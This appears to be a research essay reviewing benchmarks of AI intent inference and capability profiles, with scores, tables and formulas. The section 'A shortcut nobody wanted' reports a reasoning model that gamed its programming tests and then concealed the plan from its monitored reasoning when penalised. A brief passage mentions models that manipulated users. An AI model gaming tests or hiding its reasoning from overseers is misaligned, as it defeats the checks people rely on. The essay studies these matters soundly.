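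Like the definition, the measure rewards consistency even when the answers are wrong. Sometimes that seems fair, as in Kunievsky and Evans's example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020, which understands a question about 2023 but gives the same outdated answer however it is worded. But a model that always took "a cheap hotel" to mean the cheapest one in the city would also pass, and it would be misreading most of its users. The questions also include everything the model needs, so the measure tests whether a model can find the intent in a complete request, not whether it would notice something the user left out.

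### What a crowd of customers wants

*COINBench* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer from online discussions what groups of consumers want. Its dataset has more than 200,000 comments on over 1,400 products. A model reads the comments about a product and writes a questionnaire. The questions should pick out what matters to people, and the answers should reflect what most of them think. The researchers then check how much of a five-level tree of opinions the questionnaire covers. The levels are where people use the product, which features they discuss, how they feel about those features, how the product compares with its rivals, and what people expect next.

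GPT-5.2 scored 23 and 26 out of 100 on the two most obvious levels, 3 on comparisons, and 0 on expectations. On a sample of 30 questionnaires, human experts averaged 22.8 across the five levels and GPT-5.2 averaged 13.2. Its claims were almost as accurate as theirs (86.7 versus 88.2), so its lower average seems to come from missing things rather than making them up.

A score of 13 is better than it looks. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the opinion tree itself instead of the comments, its average over all products rose from 11.6 to only 20.8. One questionnaire evidently can't cover most of the tree, so the experts may have been close to the practical maximum.

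The smallest models did very badly. Among the others, technical skill barely predicted the score: GPT-4o got 10.4, GPT-5 got 10.8, the reasoning model o3 got 9.5, and a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got 11.3. We would expect this pattern if models need some minimum of general capability to infer what people want but gain little from having more. A crude measure would also produce it, and matching sentences to a tree by their similarity is fairly crude. The paper also reports results for GPT-5.2 despite listing the inability to test it as a limitation.

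### Requests with a piece missing

When a request leaves out information, an agent can ask for it, look for it or guess. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that models could already do and deleted information from the instructions, such as what to deliver, which threshold to apply or where to find a file. It then ran agents on the shortened versions to see how much the deletions mattered. In some conditions, the agents could question a simulated user, another language model that had the deleted information.

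The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts. The coding tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software problems. The tool tasks come from MCP-Atlas, where a model has to choose and operate external tools.

| Tasks | Model | Full instructions | Gap, no questions | Gap, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
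| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11% |
| Coding | Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12% |
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81% |
| Coding | Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0% |
| Tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| Tools | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% |
| Tools | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |
| Tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |

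Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever asked questions when coding, but it had less need to. In Pu and colleagues' earlier trials, agents had never succeeded on 31 of the 100 shortened coding tasks. Sonnet completed 79 of the 100 without asking anything, so it must have solved at least ten of those 31, probably by inferring the missing details from the code. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on terse requests like those of real users, also treats inference from the existing code as a reasonable alternative to asking. A model that asks few questions may therefore be failing to notice missing details, or it may be good at inferring them.

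GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking questions on the coding tasks, but a language model acting as judge found some fault with the quality of its questions in 97% of the attempts in which it asked any, most often because it had packed several questions into one. It also asked more than it needed to in 38% of those attempts. The Gemini models more often asked too little.

It's hard to say whether models with more technical skill do better on these tasks. On the tool tasks with questions allowed, Opus 4.5 came first and Gemini 3 Flash last, as one might expect. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 came third with full instructions and first when the instructions had gaps and it could ask questions. But each score has a margin of error of up to about ten points. Pu and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks that the models could do, which leaves little variation in technical skill to compare with success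 at inferring intent.

How often a model asks also depends on the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on underspecified office tasks, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had used tasks from the same collection and found rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but their rates differ by 32 to 56 percentage points. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their work. That could be too late if, for example, the assistant is moving a dentist appointment and has already given up the old slot.

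### A task with no goal

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, with full instructions and with six kinds of gap in the instructions. One task shows how much the results depend on the scoring. With full instructions, the agent must count the lines in a text file and submit the number. In the vague version, the request is to "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." In the version with no goal, the agent learns where the file is and what it must not do, but not what it should do.

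In all three versions, an agent passes only if it submits the line count. Most people who read the vague request would expect a few sentences about the file's contents, but an agent that writes them fails. An agent that asks what the user wants also fails, because nobody replies and it can't finish the task. An agent that passes on the vague request was probably lucky or found a clue in its tools, although Huang and colleagues tried to remove such clues. Asking for the goal is the right response when a request doesn't have one, so the scoring penalises the agents that handled the request best.

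Huang and colleagues partly correct for this by estimating what would have happened if someone had answered. They replace the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model, in the same software, on the full version of the task. If $C$ is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the actual result and $F$ is the average with full instructions, the estimate for the run is

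$$J^{\text{clar}}=(1-C)J+CF.$$

Success averaged 76.5% with full instructions and 12.5% with no goal, which the correction raises to 36.6%. If all the runs in which the models asked questions would otherwise have failed, this 24.1-point increase means that they asked in roughly 31% of runs. The same calculation gives about 4% when a rule was missing instead of a goal. A missing rule is easier to overlook than a missing goal because the request usually still looks complete.

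No model succeeded when a rule was missing, but the scheduling task shows why this is weak evidence of misunderstanding. The full instructions forbid the agent to open certain protected files. In the version with the missing rule, Huang and colleagues deleted that ban and told the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". Opening the files still counted as a violation, although nobody could infer a ban from a request that invites the opposite.

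The models' ranking did not follow their technical skill. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with full instructions, but across the six kinds of gap they had the two lowest average success rates of the five models, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest, at 24.8%. Giving credit for questions did not change the order. But with gaps like the one in the line-count task, a higher rank may partly reflect luckier guesses about what the evaluator wanted.

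How often a model asked questions also depended on its harness, the software that runs it as an agent by supplying its context and carrying out its actions. Huang and colleagues ran the same five models with four harnesses. On average, the models asked questions in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. So a good deal of a model's apparent readiness to ask comes from the harness.

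### When users speak for themselves

Researchers usually create a gap between what a request says and what the user wants by editing a precise instruction. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to play 44 people, including older adults, students and experts, who asked an agent in their own words to do something in a web browser. The agent saw only the conversation and could ask up to five questions. The nine models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results are closer to the current state of AI than most.

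On average, the models met 69% of the requirements when they received the original instruction and 44% when a simulated user made the request. Every model did worse, by between 28% and 45% of its original score. The researchers looked for the main cause wherever a model scored lower than it had with the original instruction:

| Main cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user said but got it wrong | 59.9% |
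| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The user had asked the agent to stop before the final step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user said | 2.1% |

So unstated wishes were a fairly small part of the problem. In most failures, the user had said what they wanted and the agent had tried to provide it. Some of these failures may still be misunderstandings, while others are probably ordinary mistakes with a website, and the category doesn't separate the two. In one possible misunderstanding, a user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers, and the agent gave her a choice of several meats. The result met three of the four formal requirements, and she rated it 2 out of 5.

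The early stops clearly show a test marking good behaviour as failure. One older user wanted to hire somebody but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending an offer. The agent stopped before sending one, and the user gave it 5 out of 5, but the automatic checker failed it because it hadn't sent anything.

Asking more questions didn't help much. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Showing it a description of the user didn't recover the loss. Agents seem to have more trouble knowing what to ask than being willing to ask.

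The ranking changed considerably between the two kinds of request. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from second place to seventh, while Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to second. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.4. This suggests that success with a precise instruction is a poor guide to success with an ordinary user. It doesn't establish that the two skills are separate, because with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Real requests could be harder still, since earlier research that the paper cites found that simulated users are more polite and talkative than real people and write more complete first messages.

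An agent that wrongly fills a gap in a request can still produce a report that looks excellent. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. Three junior researchers reworded their questions after seeing an answer. Their first versions most often lacked scope, such as a period or a population, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions. The resulting reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before, so checking the citations wouldn't reveal that a report had answered a different question. The agents often failed to detect that something was missing, and even when they did, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches also drew less on the user's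 words and more on what the model had learned in training.

### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

The dentist's assistant could know that its user would mind a clash and still fail to use that knowledge when picking a slot. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of this kind of failure. Each of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, such as the one about Mary and the mouldy crisps, comes with three two-choice questions about the character.

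| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models in the first four rows are now old, but DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 came out in 2025 and still had a large gap. Technical progress doesn't seem to have closed it reliably, because GPT-5 is far better at mathematics and programming than o1-preview but did worse on both of the harder questions. GPT-5 also scored the same on behaviour as Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. These figures can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

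Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 10% means the model is repeatedly making the same mistake. In one story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When asked to think step by step, it explained that the neighbour would be concerned about the snake, which the neighbour couldn't see. The model had reasoned from its own knowledge instead of the neighbour's. On the last kind of question, it may also have understood "reasonable" differently. The question doesn't specify whose point of view to take, and buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea to someone who knows about the mould.

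When Gu and colleagues added the question about the character's knowledge and the model's own answer to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. This reminder contained no new facts about the story, since the model had produced the answer itself, but it identified which fact to use. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less.

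Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on what the character knows and 28.9% on what the character will do, and a reminder raised the second score to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same stories and got 88.1% and 38.5%. The gap is large in both studies, but its size depends on how the researchers obtain the answers. Saxena and colleagues also caution that improvement with help doesn't prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge.

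### A shortcut nobody wanted

A model can also understand what people want, be able to provide it, and still do something else. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, March 2025) describes a reasoning model trained on programming tasks and rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. The model sometimes found ways to pass without writing code that worked. In its written reasoning, it called the plan a hack and then carried it out.

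Without that reasoning, an observer would have seen only code that didn't do its job, and could easily have concluded that the model had misunderstood the task. Explaining the task further would have been the wrong remedy, because the model's description suggests it knew this was not what the programmers intended, much as Bensinger's genie knows what the wish meant. When OpenAI tried penalising the model for writing about such plans, the model learned to leave them out of its reasoning but continued to cheat. This removes the evidence needed to tell whether a model misunderstood the task or was disposed to cheat.

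The case came from a training run, so it doesn't show how often a finished assistant behaves like this towards a user. But one clear example is enough to show that bad behaviour doesn't prove a model failed to infer intent.

### What a behavioural score can hide

Leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance that an assistant does what its user meant is a product:

$$P(\text{does it})=P(\text{infers it})\times P(\text{uses it}\mid\text{infers it})\times P(\text{is disposed to}\mid\text{infers and could use it}).$$

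Suppose one model infers an unstated constraint 95% of the time, uses the inference in 60% of those cases, and is always disposed to act on it. It does the right thing 57% of the time. A second model infers the constraint only 75% of the time, but it uses the inference in 90% of those cases and is then disposed to act on it 95% of the time. It does the right thing about 64% of the time. A test of behaviour would rank the second model higher, although the first is much better at inferring what users want.

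Technical training may well make a model better at keeping track of information through a long task. Its score on a behavioural test of intent would then rise along with its mathematics score, even if it inferred no more than before. The test would load on the general factor only because models had become better at using what they infer. Disposition can weaken that loading. If developers reward the strongest coding models for finishing without interruptions, those models may ask fewer questions than weaker ones while detecting just as many gaps.

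Pu and colleagues have evidence that how often a model asks questions depends partly on its willingness to ask. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on the same tool tasks with different notes about the user. It asked 124 questions in 300 attempts when the note described a busy executive to be interrupted only if necessary, and 266 when the note said the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer. Someone who saw only the first result would probably underestimate how many of the gaps Sonnet could recognise.

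But the second note also told the model, "Do not guess." That strongly hints that something is missing, and people don't normally add such a warning to a request. Even supplying a tool for asking questions is a hint, as is the way researchers create the gap. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident, wrong assumptions when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail. Deleting the detail altogether may make its absence easier to notice. Their benchmark uses only deletions, but real users often write phrases like "the file," so its scores could overstate how often a model would notice an ordinary gap.

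A better test would present each request in several ways. For the dentist appointment, researchers could ask one copy of a model whether its user would mind a time that clashes with a meeting, and give another copy only the original message, the calendar and the booking form. A third copy could get the same materials and a reminder to check for unstated constraints. The direct question states the constraint, so the score on it is an upper estimate of how often the model would think of the constraint unprompted. The share of clash-free bookings from the original message, minus the share expected from picking an available appointment at random, is a lower estimate. If the reminder raises the result most of the way from the lower estimate to the upper one, the model probably had the knowledge but didn't use it.

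## Uneven capability profiles

If researchers agreed on a good test of intent inference, they could add it to capability profiles and see whether models were better at inferring intent than at mathematics or planning. Profiles usually show that models are much better at some things than at others. That seems to conflict with the finding that one general factor accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores, but both can be true. Three invented models show how:

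| | Mathematics | Intent | Gap | Mathematics, rescaled | Intent, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 30 points | −1 | −1 |
| Model B | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1 | 1 |

The two scores correlate at exactly 1, so a single factor accounts for all the variation, yet every model scores 30 points lower on inferring intent than on mathematics. Factor analysis does not detect this gap because the analyst first rescales each test by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which is 15 points for both tests here. The rescaled scores, shown in the last two columns, are identical. Rescaling removes any weakness that every model shares to the same degree, however serious it is.

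Adding a person who scores 30% in mathematics and 90% on intent lowers the correlation across the four test-takers from 1 to −0.54, although the models' scores have not changed. The single factor described how the models differ from one another, and the person differs from them in another way.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses "jagged" in a slightly different sense, to describe a model that answers one prompt correctly but gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks similar. A score like Model C's 60% on intent could come from a model that always misreads sarcasm but never misreads a booking request, in which case its user can learn when to be careful. But if the model misreads 40% of every kind of request, the user can't tell which message will go wrong.

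### People on the same scale as models

In 2026, researchers did something similar with real data by adding people to an extended version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the opposite. No single scale can produce both orderings, so the researchers gave each test-taker $m$ four abilities, $\theta_{m1}$ to $\theta_{m4}$. The expected score on benchmark $b$ is then

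$$g_b+(1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{bk}\theta_{mk}-d_b\Big),$$

where $g_b$ is the score from guessing, $a_{bk}$ is how much ability $k$ counts for that benchmark, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the usual S-shaped curve. The test-takers included nine tiers of people, from an average person to committees of experts.

By late summer 2026, the best models outperformed every tier of people in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They roughly matched a skilled generalist on long agentic tasks. On abstract puzzles, they were above the average person but below experts in most runs of the analysis. The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests, which nobody had run on the newest models.

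None of the four abilities is about understanding people. The table of scores is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that certain tiers of people are at least as good as others at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently.

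The second assumption would be a problem in a study of intent inference. If a developer's new model were better at programming but worse at working out what users want, the analysis would be biased towards finding an improvement in both. Test results can outweigh the assumption, but only if the model has taken tests that reveal the decline.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also compares models with people, but takes its list of abilities from a theory of human intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

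Social intelligence isn't one of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the ten already cover it, counting empathy as common sense and recognising facial expressions as part of describing images. Theory of mind is worth two points within reasoning, so a system could score 98 out of 100 without it. GPT-4 got neither point and GPT-5 got both. The example question, about Mary and the mouldy crisps, asks only whether she is likely to know about the mould. In the original test, GPT-5 was far worse at predicting what such characters would do than at judging what they knew.

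### Rating the questions first

A gap between two percentages depends on how hard the questions are. If an easier intent test raised every model's score by 30 points, the gap in the invented example would disappear. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating the questions before they rate the models. Their method is called ADeLe, after "annotated demand levels".

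It has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as quantitative reasoning, five are for kinds of knowledge, one is for how unusual a question is, and one is for how long a competent person would need to answer it. One of the cognitive scales, "mind modelling and social cognition", covers reasoning about other agents' beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. Rubrics describe each level and give three example questions for it.

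GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with the consensus of five people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To measure one of a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are interested in. They work out the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve, which has roughly the form

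$$P(\text{correct}\mid d)=\sigma\big(s(a-d)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the demand, $s$ is how steeply success falls, and $a$ is the ability, which is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters answered 62% of the relevant questions on natural science and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would lower the model's percentage to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The ability estimate also uses only that model's answers, whereas a factor score can change whenever an analyst adds other models to the sample.

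Among the 15 models profiled, the reasoning models were better at mind modelling, including small ones that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Non-reasoning models generally levelled off at around 4, while some reasoning models still answered some of the hardest questions correctly. Model size mainly affected knowledge. Mind modelling therefore seems to belong with mathematics and logic, which also improved in the reasoning models.

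However, the result for mind modelling rests on only about 300 questions, and the reasoning models differed from the others in more ways than their reasoning. Experiments that switch a single model's thinking on and off have produced much more mixed results. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a press release about the study, lists "understanding what a user is actually asking" among the surprising results. This description goes beyond what the scale measures, since most of the questions come from exams and reasoning tests, and none of the benchmarks consists of real users' requests.

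The ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model answers correctly and one that it doesn't, a predictor using the ratings gives the first a higher chance of a correct answer about 84% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 75% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. But a predictor using only six of the ratings does almost as well as one using all of them, so these results don't show that the mind-modelling scale in particular is sound.

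### Social understanding among the strengths

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a much larger number of social questions. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks on 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight. They estimated all eight ability levels together for each of six systems, none of which is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

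A question usually requires several abilities at once, and their statistical model gives extra weight to the weakest. If question $j$ requires $K_j$ abilities, the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(z_j)$, with

$$z_j=\alpha-\log\Big(\frac{1}{K_j}\sum_k e^{-(c_k-D_{jk})}\Big),$$

where $c_k$ is the system's level on ability $k$, $D_{jk}$ is the demand, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0 and a question requires two abilities. The system is 3 levels above the demand on social cognition and 1 level below it on planning. Simply averaging the two margins would predict success 73% of the time, and counting only the weaker ability would predict 27%. The formula gives 42%.

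| Ability | Share of questions that require it | Accuracy on those questions | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and conceptual knowledge | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 |
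| Reasoning about means and objects | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Keeping track of unseen objects | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Social cognition ranked second and planning sixth. The profiles had similar shapes, and levels varied much more between abilities than between systems. With this pattern, a factor analysis would miss most of the unevenness.

The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it reached 4.25. The next best reached 2.37, and the other four averaged about 1.3. Systems differed much less in knowledge and language. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, did comparatively well on social cognition, which was also Gemini 2.5 Flash's strongest area. If the same held for many more systems, social understanding would be high but only loosely related to overall capability. That would fit Carlsmith's view that models learn human concepts early.

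But the ranking of the abilities depends on how the researchers wrote the rubrics. If they had numbered the social levels 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 5, the same answers would have produced an estimate for social cognition about one level higher. Prunty and colleagues say that level 4 on one scale isn't equivalent to level 4 on another. Accuracy scores avoid this problem, but they put social cognition only eight points ahead of planning, and the questions for the two abilities may not be equally hard.

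The roughly 8,200 questions that required social cognition were also fairly easy by the rubric's standard, with 92% at levels 1 or 2. Most of the battery's questions about people's minds came from written tests such as BigToM, FANToM, OpenToM and EmoBench. FANToM dates from 2023, so the systems may have seen its questions in training.

### Social understanding among the deficits

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) name six areas where current systems are weak, two of which involve understanding people: social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. They attribute the weaknesses to training data. Text and images record what people did and said but mostly omit the thoughts and feelings behind it, so models don't learn them well. They propose training on richer evidence of how people think, including eye movements, spoken accounts of their reasoning,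 and brain recordings.

The explanation is plausible, although novels, diaries and advice columns contain a great deal about what people think and feel. The evidence for a social deficit is weaker. A table they adapted from other researchers puts social reasoning, theory of mind and empathy in its lowest tier, but that tier is called "rarely explored", which describes how much research has been done more than how well the models perform. They also examined 37 benchmarks that developers had used when releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Very few tested abilities in this tier, though τ²-bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer, clearly did.

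That supports the claim that developers seldom measure social understanding, but it doesn't show whether models are good or bad at it. Mineault and colleagues also cite models that manipulated users or encouraged self-harm. Those failures are serious, but a model that manipulates someone may understand that person quite well.

Missing data may not fully explain uneven skills. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network trained to make predictions about boards. The right prediction depended on a category, which depended on a sum. A simple probe could read the sum from the network's internal activity on 97–98% of boards, yet the network still made mistakes, and its category errors clustered near the sums at which the category changes. Some of the unevenness also appeared in comparisons where the training data were identical. The network is much simpler than a language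 model, but the pattern resembles a language model that correctly identifies that Mary can't see the mould, then predicts that she will put the crisps back.

### A week in a simulated household

The most direct evidence of a social weakness in recent models comes from *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026). This benchmark puts a model in control of a household robot for simulated weeks. The model receives images of the rooms, talks to the residents, fetches things, and can consult records of earlier conversations. Another language model generates the residents' reactions. The 750 scored episodes include versions of 15 social skills, and the models tested include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

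Averaged over the best model from each of six developers, the scores on some of these skills were:

| Skill | Example | Episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding hints, and handling ambiguous instructions | A resident says it's arctic indoors, and the robot should turn on the heating | about 88% |
| Remembering people and their preferences | A resident asks for "the usual", and the robot should bring unsweetened black coffee | 87.4% |
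| Theory of mind | A resident asks for an apple that someone threw away while she was out, and the robot should tell her | 66.1% |

All six models did better on memory than on theory of mind. The size of the gap depends a good deal on one model, which passed only 26.7% of the theory-of-mind episodes, while the other five averaged 74%. Each skill had about 30 episodes, so each model's score is also quite uncertain.

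The models did well at understanding hints and deciding whether to ask about an unclear request, but they struggled to keep track of what each resident knew. For intent inference, the high scores are at least as interesting as the low ones, because the first two skills are close to what an assistant needs when someone wants to move a dentist appointment. A single score for social understanding would average all three skills and hide the difference.

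### Does live interaction explain the disagreement?

Prunty and colleagues used written questions and found a strength in models' understanding of people, while LUDIUS used live interaction and found a weakness. The scores within LUDIUS are evidence against attributing this difference mainly to live interaction. Models did not struggle with hints, even though the hints take place in the same live setting as the ambiguous instructions and theory-of-mind episodes.

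Interaction lowers some scores, mostly because it makes it harder for a model to act on what it has worked out. In the household of an older couple, GPT-4o attempted something socially appropriate in 61% of episodes but succeeded in only 27%. It often failed because it wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 93% and 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate rose from 46.2% to 79.5% when Kim and colleagues improved the software around it, adding better-organised commands, a way to search its memories and clearer instructions.

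Differences in what the tests require probably explain more. A robot can work out that "arctic" means cold from little more than the remark and the room. The apple task requires it to remember who was present earlier and keep its own knowledge separate from the resident's. A written question can require this too, but few of Prunty and colleagues' social questions were demanding. Some of the theory-of-mind episodes in LUDIUS also require tact. If a resident has told a white lie about a cake, a robot that understands what everyone believes can still fail by revealing the truth.

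Nobody has yet given the same models the LUDIUS episodes as written questions. If theory-of-mind scores stayed near 66%, that would mean the episodes are hard. If they rose to match the scores for hints, live interaction would better explain the current 66%.

### Whether intent inference leads or lags

In the invented example, if a system could do serious damage once it scored 75% in mathematics, Model B's 45% for inferring intent would be the score that matters. A profile can supply that score, but it can show whether one skill leads or lags another only if both are measured in a common unit.

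One candidate is the share of people who can do the same thing. ADeLe's designers had roughly this in mind, and intended each level to be reached by about a tenth as many people as the one below. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked the scales against results from school assessments and reasoning tests, using language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do. The steps were very unequal. Each additional level made success about 5 times rarer for knowledge and 17 times rarer for attention. Over three levels, success became about 130 times rarer for knowledge and 4,900 times rarer for attention.

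The method failed for mind modelling. Questions with higher ratings seemed slightly easier for people, probably because the data contained so few of them. The scale also looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a simple false-belief story might be at level 4. Under the tenfold rule, as Romero and colleagues write it, only $10^{0.5-4}$ of people, or about one in 3,000, should succeed at that level. Yet most six- to nine-year-olds passed the similar story about Maxi's chocolate. A model with an ability of 4 on both mind modelling and mathematics could therefore be ordinary at mind modelling and exceptional at mathematics.

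Language models probably compare less well with people at inferring intent than at answering science questions. The best models outscore every tier of human expert on science tests but fail about one in eight of the hints and ambiguous requests in LUDIUS, most of which an adult would presumably find easy. However, LUDIUS has no human scores, and some of those failures come from operating the robot rather than inferring intent.

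A system with superhuman skills in other areas could understand people no better than a considerate adult does and still be good enough at inferring intent for most errands. But mistakes add up as people ask it to do more. If an assistant misreads 2% of requests, someone who sends it ten a day will see about one mistake every five days, while a company that sends it 10,000 a day will see about 200 daily. Greater technical skill is likely to make each mistake more consequential.
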